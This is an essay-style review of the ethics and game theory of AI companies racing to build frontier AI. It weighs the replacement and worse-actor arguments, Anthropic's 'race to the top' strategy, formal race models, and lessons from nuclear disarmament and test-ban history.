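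On this test, a builder who is certain to be replaced by an identical builder does no harm. But Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In another of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

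If two companies were each building a system that would cause the same disaster, they would be in much the same position as the two shooters. Parfit's principle is harder to apply to the weapons scientist, because his replacement has not done anything yet. The argument that someone else will build it is therefore weaker when a rival is already building it, even though that rival is the best evidence that someone else would.

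Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a person whose act makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. She thinks appeals to fairness run into the same problem, because it is unclear why fairness would require an act that couldn't play a significant part in bringing about the result. Glover had also doubted that fairness helps much. He noted that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, points out that people who care about fairness may object to free riding even when it burdens nobody. In either case, fairness is a reason for a builder to do its part in a shared effort, but a poor reason to stop before any other builder has.

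Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers the claim that one person's act makes no difference by pointing out that people are rarely certain of this. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who doesn't know which one she is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, or one on average. Resignations from an AI company might work in a similar way. Most would change nothing, but one might be enough to delay a product or persuade a legislator. However, the calculation depends on the chance of making a difference being as large as in the butcher example, and nobody knows how many resignations it would take.

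Pinkert considered cases in which people do know what others would do. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, each with 100 workers. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish that 100 people downstream live on. If both factories produce cleanly, all 300 people keep their livelihoods. If both pollute, only the 200 workers keep theirs. If only one produces cleanly, it goes out of business and the fish die anyway, so only the other factory's 100 workers keep theirs. Each owner would pollute even if the other did not, and each knows this about the other.

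Judged only by its results, each owner's decision to pollute is right, because 100 people would lose their livelihoods if that owner alone stopped. Pinkert accepted this but still thought something was wrong with the owners. Ann would keep polluting even if Ben stopped, although the fishing community would then be saved if she stopped too. In his view, a good agent does what is best given how others act, and would also have done what was best if they had acted differently. He therefore condemned Ann's unwillingness to cooperate but not her pollution.

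If Pinkert is right, a builder can't excuse itself by saying that its rivals would build it anyway unless it is a conditional cooperator, meaning that it would stop if they did. Pinkert recognised a difficulty when people choose at the same time. Ann can't see what Ben does, so she can only act on what she expects him to do. AI companies that train models in secret are often in her position, though they could partly solve the problem by letting outsiders observe their training. Pinkert's example also assumes that Ann and Ben can't discuss a common plan, but the heads of AI companies can.

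### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that seems to fit the replacement argument perfectly. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health, has a family to support, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the work will go on without him, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue it with more zeal.

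If only results matter, George should take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Asking him to set it aside whenever doing so would produce better results would, he thought, be an attack on George's integrity.

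The philosopher Scott Wisor replied that George is also committed to his family, and presumably cares how many people the weapons kill as well as whether he makes them. If his refusal leaves his children in need and leads to deadlier weapons, it is odd to call him a model of integrity. Wisor thought integrity meant being faithful to all of one's important commitments. George could therefore take the job reluctantly and keep his integrity, but not if he then accepted every promotion and moved to a worse weapons maker for a larger bonus.

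Glover was harder on Williams. In another of Williams's stories, a traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Glover could admire a man who could not bring himself to do it, though he thought such a man was too strongly governed by a good trait. He had less sympathy for someone who refused because he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die. He argued that we can admire the character that leads to a choice and still think the choice was wrong.

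George's case is persuasive in large part because he is poor, has no other offers, and knows exactly who will replace him. A sought-after AI researcher who could earn a good living elsewhere cannot say their family needs the job, and can usually only guess who would take it instead. Williams's objection still applies to the researcher, because it does not depend on who the replacement is. Someone who believes that superintelligence may kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, even if somebody else is ready to.

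### When the replacement would be worse

The older colleague tells George that the other candidate would do more damage, which is the worse-actor argument: refusing makes things worse because the replacement would do more harm. Anthropic's "calculated bet" on being at the frontier itself has the same form. Wisor examined this argument in 2014. He set conditions for it that people who use it often leave out:

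- A is an agent of at least average morals, considering an act that A ought not to do if other things are equal.
- B, whose morals are below average, intends to do it if A does not.
- The consequences would be much worse if B did it.
- A can easily and reliably foresee both B's intention and how much worse the result would be.
- Only one of them can do the act at any given time, so A keeps B out by doing it.

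When these conditions hold, Wisor argued, A's act becomes easier to justify as the difference in harm grows. If the difference is large enough, A may even have a duty to act. But the act is still objectionable. In the terms used earlier, it is a pro tanto wrong that stronger reasons outweigh, and it leaves A with responsibilities such as compensating the people it harms.

Wisor's main business example is Talisman, a Canadian oil company. It held a minority stake in a venture whose revenues helped Sudan's government fight a war in which civilians suffered terribly. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation. According to Wisor, the new owner was less responsive to campaigners and less likely to improve security, labour and environmental practices or to fund local projects. Canada's government, which had regularly pressed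 Sudan over human rights, also lost influence. The sale is good evidence that another company will take over an oil field, but weaker evidence about how much worse that company will be, since much of Wisor's comparison concerns what the buyer was likely to do.

He thought such replacement had become more common. In the 1980s, campaigners against apartheid could hope to reach most of the countries whose companies might invest in South Africa. By the time Talisman left Sudan, there were too many other possible investors to persuade. Frontier AI is more like the South African case, because very few companies can afford to develop it. That makes replacement less certain and an agreement among the possible replacements more realistic.

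Two kinds of moral theory would settle the question, and Wisor rejected both. One forbids certain acts absolutely, whatever others will do. He asked its supporters to imagine that George's refusal leads to a weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. The other counts only results. Suppose an officer is ordered to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers, and knows that if he refuses, his deputy will kill the same 1,000 and also break someone else's finger. Under this theory, the officer would have a duty to lead the massacre. Wisor found this absurd, and concluded that both the act and the consequences must count. He added that morality can never require a decent person to commit the very worst acts, though it might permit them. He did not say how large a difference in harm would justify taking part, so two people could accept his account and still disagree about Anthropic.

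Uncertainty weakens the worse-actor argument without defeating it. Wisor held that the argument should count for less as A becomes less sure that B will step in, and as the difference in harm shrinks. A 40% chance might still matter if the replacement would wreck peace talks and prolong a war by decades. Suppose A would do 10 units of harm and B 30. If B is certain to step in, A prevents 20 units by acting. If the chance is one in four, refusing leads to 7.5 units on average, less than the 10 that A would cause. The two options are equal when the chance is one in three. Anyone who thinks the act is also wrong in itself should demand a higher chance.

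Wisor deliberately excluded two kinds of case. In the first, harms add up, as when each extra arms dealer in a war zone puts more weapons into people's hands. In the second, a very large number of people might cause a harm that any one of them could cause alone, as when hundreds of companies may each dump enough waste to spoil the same river. In both kinds of case, acting first does not prevent someone else from acting.

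A technology race looks much more like these excluded cases than like Talisman's oil field. When a careful company starts to build frontier models, its rivals don't stop. The world gets the careful company's models as well as theirs, so the company would have to show both that its rivals are worse and that it takes money, staff or customers they would otherwise have had, or changes how they behave.

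Parts of the race fit Wisor's conditions. Only one person can hold a given post in a laboratory, and a government may award a contract to a single company, so an employee or a bidder can keep out a worse one. Being first might also fit them, if the first company to build superintelligence could prevent others from building it. But that is a reason to win the race, which is an odd aim for a company that is asking everyone to slow down. The argument also works only if the company can control what it has built, and those who call for restraint doubt that it can.

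### When everyone is doing it

People in business more often defend an act by saying that their competitors already do it than by saying that a competitor would do it if they didn't. Ronald Green, who taught business ethics at Dartmouth College, argued in 1991 that the claim that competitors already do it is sometimes a valid justification, because competitors' conduct often leaves managers with hard choices. He proposed five conditions for deciding when widespread but undesirable behaviour justifies joining in, and tested them on a series of business cases. The conditions are prima facie, so an act that meets them is justified unless something else counts against it.

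Richard DeGeorge objected in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and companies try it when they pay bribes abroad. When Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom, he asked for mercy if ten just men could be found there. He did not claim that anyone was just for doing what all the others did. Green defended his position in a reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991).

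DeGeorge's examples show that the excuse is often bad, which Green's conditions already allow for, but they are weaker evidence that it is always bad. A manager who would bankrupt the firm by being the only one to refuse is in a different position from a child who wants to stay out late. But the size of the harm must also count. A shop that opens on a public holiday because its competitors do may deprive its staff of a day's rest. A company that builds something it thinks could kill large numbers of people, most of them not its competitors, needs a far better reason than that its competitors are building it too.

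## Whether a more careful builder lowers the total risk

A careful company that joins a technology race doesn't replace a careless one, so the worse-actor argument can't justify joining unless the company's arrival changes how the race goes. Amodei thinks Anthropic's arrival has done so. In the second of his pacing essays, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

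If the risk depends on such choices, a company that chooses well might reduce the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. Amodei calls this the race to the top, in which companies use competition to spread safer practices through the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff, which pushes competitors to match them. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He concludes that a company run this way can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

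Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still improve others' practices from behind, though less powerfully. His defence therefore depends on whether better practices reduce risk more than the extra speed increases it.

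### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the gains and losses combine. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if the builders coordinate and 20% if they don't, and the chance that they coordinate is 30%. The total risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

A careful company now enters. Without coordination, it has a one-third chance of winning the race, and the risk is 14% if it wins. The risk without coordination therefore falls to 18%, the average of 14%, 20% and 20%, and the total risk falls to 14.1%. The table shows what happens if entry has other effects too.

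| What entry does | Chance of coordination | Risk without coordination | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 30% | 20% | 15.5% |
| A careful company enters, and nothing else changes | 30% | 18% | 14.1% |
| Entry also adds 2 points of risk to every uncoordinated builder | 30% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Entry adds the 2 points and makes coordination less likely | 25% | 20% | 16.25% |
| Entry adds the 2 points, but the company's advocacy makes coordination more likely | 40% | 20% | 14% |

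The company is 6 points safer than its rivals but wins only a third of the time, so its care lowers the total risk by 2 points. If its entry makes everyone rush enough to add 2 points, the gain disappears. Raising the chance of coordination by ten points lowers the total risk by 1.5 points in the last three rows, slightly more than the 1.4-point reduction from the company's care.

The table leaves out the effect Amodei relies on most, which is that rivals become safer. A company that seldom wins can still do a lot of good if others copy it. Suppose entry adds the 2 points, but rivals copy enough of the newcomer's practices to reduce their own risk by 3 points. Since a rival wins two-thirds of the time, the risk without coordination falls by 2 points, and the total returns to 14.1%.

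### What models of races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

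Skipping safety therefore raises a team's score by exactly the amount of safety it gives up. If *μ* is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so skipping safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning. If *μ* is small, a reckless team can beat a more capable one.

Teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on the same level of safety, and the risk of disaster is

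1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving the enmity among three teams reduces their risk from 67% to 33%.

The result changes if every team can see every other team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses safety of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If a new team then enters 0.3 behind the leader, it has no chance of winning, but the leader reduces its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

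In this model, knowledge makes the race riskier on average. Two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 face a risk of 67% when they can see each other's capabilities, compared with 50% when they know nothing. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes how rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners to win.

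Extra teams usually add risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough to winning. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

All the teams in the model have the same values, so none is more careful by nature, and none can copy another's safety techniques. The model therefore can't show that the race to the top fails. It does show that a close competitor gives the leader less room for caution, and the benefits of copying would have to outweigh that added risk. It also gives some support to the idea that a company with a long lead can use the extra time to work on safety.

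In most newer models, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off. But the economists also find that cautious entry by a public body can improve matters in some conditions. This is the closest result in these models to Amodei's claim, though a public body may not need to win customers as Anthropic does.

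Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has each laboratory choose how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Laboratories under a common rule accept another month's delay if it reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of danger, by at least 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate *r*. For *N* racing laboratories the required reduction is

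*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the second term, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, the two terms add up to 8.3%, so the laboratories refuse delays that would make all of them much safer.

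In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. With three laboratories under a common rule, it is 6%. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and calls the numbers illustrative, so the direction of the differences matters more than their size.

In the same model, a company may lower the total risk by publishing its safety research. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive for every laboratory, the risk falls from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. The laboratories respond by going faster, which raises the risk to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

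The effect of safety research on total risk also depends on how the research helps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety work advances. The firms find it easier to keep to a safe pace if the threshold rises faster, but harder if exceeding it becomes less dangerous, because racing is then less risky for them. A company that publishes ways to make risky models somewhat less risky could therefore encourage racing, even though each technique is useful.

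*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some of this behaviour in a simplified race, where participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, which is a little encouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example. But participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A careful company that pulls ahead may therefore set a good example while also putting pressure on its rivals to develop less safely.

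### What rivals have copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which tied the safeguards on each model to how dangerous the model's abilities were. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but Anthropic was not the only influence. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Anthropic has since weakened its own policy, and competition could lead other companies to follow that example too.

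Amodei's own recent example is Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord that month. Gan points out that it is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

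The best evidence for the race to the top may be that its critics partly accept it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that it may mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't much care about, leading other companies to overestimate how much candidates care about it. That mistake would still usually push those companies towards better practice.

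Nobody has measured how much these practices reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In the worked example, rivals had to become 3 points safer to make up for 2 points of acceleration. The frameworks and audits could reduce the risk by more than that, or hardly at all if a company ignores them under pressure.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and resigned about two years later. In his open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, first dated November 26, 2026, and updated on December 1, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence was good for the world. He thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, by helping Chinese developers catch up through distillation (training a model on the outputs of another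 developer's model), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Zarkesh gives no figures for any of these, and while at Anthropic he saw more of its decisions than of its rivals', but each is plausible. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release a competing product, so one company's success can speed up another. That episode is evidence about OpenAI's effect, though, and Anthropic's could be smaller.

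METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up.

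This is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but only indirect evidence that it has sped up anyone else. OpenAI and Google might have moved just as fast without it. METR also compared Anthropic with its own past. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because the benchmarks had understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Still, rivals have more reason to hurry when a leader doubles its speed.

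Anthropic itself treats the acceleration effect as real. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may stop rivals from copying its methods, but they can still see its products and try to match them. Secrecy also makes an agreed pace harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more to gain by breaking one when their progress stays hidden for longer, because they can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

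### How much safer the careful builder is

Mowshowitz sees Anthropic as running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far from safe enough. The result of the worked example depends heavily on that judgement. If a victory by the careful company carried a risk of 19% instead of 14%, its care would reduce the total risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and a very small acceleration would cancel the gain. Mowshowitz also asks why the company must lead at all, since Amodei accepts that it can pull others upward from second place.

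CA23 describes a different plan, inferred from what Anthropic does. On this account, the company is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause, use its lead for alignment research, and go on to build something decisive. CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time for the pause. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader with rivals close behind can take few safety precautions without losing its lead.

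Amodei says in a footnote that he isn't trying to build safe AI first, which contradicts this account of the plan. But the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has pointed out that Anthropic said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei accepted that this comment, among other things, could have been handled better.

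In his fuller reply to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei argued that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. He thinks these far outweigh the items on Calvin's list, such as huge contracts for computing power. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the choices. CA23 also grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.

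These replies support the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. They don't establish that it lowers the total risk, because a company can make many careful choices that require sacrifices and still add more risk by speeding up everyone else than those choices remove. Amodei says the track record validates the strategy, but nobody can compare that record with what would have happened without Anthropic.

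### What entry does to cooperation

Zarkesh is most worried about Anthropic's effect on cooperation. Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That gives it an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Altman, because a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh believes dogmatic and hawkish views of competitors and China have already held back agreements at home and abroad. He fears Anthropic will struggle to accept any form of pacing under which it would lose its position, since there will always be reasonable objections to the details.

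Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Laboratories guard these figures closely, and he calls their release "a true olive branch". He admits that the measure is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is and that OpenAI may prefer it for competitive reasons. Anthropic could therefore have good or selfish reasons to reject it, and he thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to tell which.

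Distrust may also weaken the race to the top. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argues that a good example has little influence on laboratories that don't trust the one setting it. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

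Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but that each fear the other may be unwilling to stop. When trust is low, they always race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. If AI companies are in this position, a company that convinces itself its rivals are reckless makes disaster more likely.

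It is less clear whether Hassabis and Amodei are in this position. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but he has since called a pause undesirable.

Being at the frontier can also help cooperation. Despite the criticism, CA23 says commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The heads of three other companies backed Amodei's September call within hours, which they might not have done for an outsider. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed people, so the call was not the only reason for their support. In the worked example, advocacy that raises the chance of coordination to 40% justifies entry despite the acceleration.

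A builder that relies on this defence also has to argue publicly that the building should be stopped. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build superintelligence because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

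### Why each builder thinks it is the careful one

The founders of several AI companies believed that another developer could not be trusted. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each of these companies added a competitor, and at most one of them can be the most careful.

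Selection explains part of this pattern. Suppose ten groups consider starting an AI company, and starting one would in fact do slightly more harm than good. Each group honestly estimates the effect of starting one, and the estimates vary. Only the groups that judge themselves unusually safe go ahead, so the companies that exist are the ones most likely to have overrated themselves. Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, and two colleagues have called this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when every group is honest, as long as any group can act on its own estimate.

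A company's staff also know about their own good intentions, their private tests and the launches they delayed, but they learn about other companies mostly through products, rumours and accidents. People who left a rival because they distrusted it will tend to notice evidence that they were right.

Self-interest may also bias how builders judge their own effect on risk. Zarkesh writes that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Zarkesh has a motive too, since someone who has resigned may want to believe that resigning was right, but his account of Anthropic's incentives could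 still be correct.

A company that overestimates its own safety can raise the total risk by entering. In the worked example, a company believes its own risk is 14% and knows that its entry adds 2 percentage points to everyone's risk. It therefore expects the total to stay at 15.5%, but if it is no safer than its rivals, the total rises to 16.9%.

Outside evaluation can catch some of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the company may have underestimated how close the next danger was. To learn whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI or Google, evaluators would need the same access to all three.

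## The case for stopping alone

Even a builder that is sure of its own care can stop without waiting for its rivals. People who favour unilateral restraint, whether by a halt or only by a slower pace, defend it in three ways:

- Building is wrong whatever others do. This is true if nobody may expose people to more than a certain risk without their agreement, the builder's own systems exceed that risk, and no benefit can make up for it.
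- Going first makes others more likely to follow. This is true if rivals can see that the builder has stopped, would rather stop than race once they see it, and have time to respond before the builder gives up.
- Stopping removes one source of danger and pressure. This lowers the total risk if rivals don't simply take over the work, and if the builder's safety research and influence were doing less good than its building did harm.

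The last claim is harder to establish for an existing company than for one that has yet to start. If Anthropic closed, rivals would hire many of its engineers, serve its customers and rent the computers it had reserved. Closing would not undo the acceleration it has already caused. A temporary halt would avoid most of these problems and might still relieve some competitive pressure. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its rivals' capabilities doubles its precautions when its lead doubles, so everyone may be safer when a close competitor drops back.

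Nobody knows how much pressure Anthropic puts on its competitors. One answer to the forum question *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* was "at least a little", though not that much. The writer reasoned that companies have ordinary reasons not to release a faulty product, but that each serious competitor makes them more willing to cut corners. If that guess is right, easing this pressure by stopping would help only slightly.

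### The debate over one-sided nuclear disarmament

Philosophers argued about a similar choice in the 1980s, when campaigners wanted Western countries to give up nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Douglas Lackey compared three policies for the United States: seeking the ability to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first, keeping only the ability to retaliate, and giving up both.

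Lackey judged the policies by their expected harm, weighting the harm of each possible result by its probability. He concluded that disarming had the lowest expected harm. It might make a Soviet attack more likely, but a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than a war in which both sides fired. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a two-sided war would kill 300 million people and a one-sided attack 100 million. If the chance of war is 5% while both sides are armed, the expected number of deaths is 15 million. Disarming would then save lives on average unless it raised the chance of an attack above 15%.

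In "Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament" (1983), Gregory Kavka replied that Lackey had underestimated the dangers to a disarmed America, which the Soviet Union could blackmail as well as attack. In an earlier paper, Kavka had proposed a different rule, that people should choose the option least likely to end in disaster when every option might and nobody has reliable numbers. He counted Soviet domination as a disaster, and thought disarming was more likely to lead to it than staying armed was to lead to nuclear war.

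Suppose that disarming brings a 2% chance of attack and a 20% chance of domination. By Lackey's method, disarming leads to 2 million expected deaths, compared with 15 million from staying armed. By Kavka's rule, disarming brings a 22% chance of disaster, compared with 5%. With these numbers, the choice depends on whether Soviet domination belongs in the same class as a nuclear war. Kavka's rule is reasonable only if the two are roughly equally bad, which is hard to accept when a nuclear war kills 300 million people.

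AI companies and their critics divide along similar lines. Someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first reasons like Kavka, and someone who fears that any builder might kill everyone reasons like Lackey. But Kavka's case for staying armed is much weaker for AI. American missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason not to fire its own, whereas an additional AI company gives its rivals no reason not to build. The nearest equivalent to deterrence is defence. Amodei writes that well-made AI will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, a careful builder that stopped would give up a means of defence along with a source of danger, though it could keep using the models it already had.

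Lackey and Kavka both weighed results, but John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez based their argument on intention in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They held that a country that threatens to destroy cities must intend to kill innocent people if the threat fails, and that such an intention is always wrong. They concluded that the West had to disarm even if the Soviet Union then dominated it.

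That argument doesn't carry over directly, because no AI company intends to kill anyone. The complaint is that AI companies impose a risk, and people impose small risks on each other whenever they drive. So the prohibition has to apply above some level of risk, and the builder can reply that its systems fall below it. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while Soares thinks the danger is so great that any bridge that dangerous would be closed. The claim that building is wrong whatever rivals do therefore still depends on a forecast about the builder's own systems.

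### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a middle course between continuing the arms race and disarming. The United States would make a series of small concessions, each inviting the Soviet Union to make one in return. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

Under Osgood's plan, the side that goes first announces each step in advance and explains that it is part of a lasting policy. It invites the other side to match the step, but takes it on the promised date whether or not the other side agrees. The other side must be able to check each step. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. If it doesn't, the first side continues with small steps for a while before giving up. Throughout, the first side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so that no single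 step leaves it defenceless.

The early steps are mainly a way to get information. While both sides are racing, neither can tell whether the other would stop if it could do so safely. A small concession gives the other side a low-risk chance to show that it would.

### What happened when one side went first

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States and Britain went ahead with theirs. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year once talks on a test ban began that autumn. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing, carried out its last two tests in early November, and then all three countries stopped.

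The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. The talks stalled over inspections, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it did so within days. It carried out more than 50 tests that year, including the largest explosion anyone has ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it still observed the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

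President Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963. He said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Khrushchev welcomed it. In July, negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as a trial of ideas like Osgood's, but he questioned how much each side had given up. For instance, Khrushchev announced an end to the production of strategic bombers, which Etzioni thought the Soviet Union was probably about to stop making anyway. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued as both countries moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

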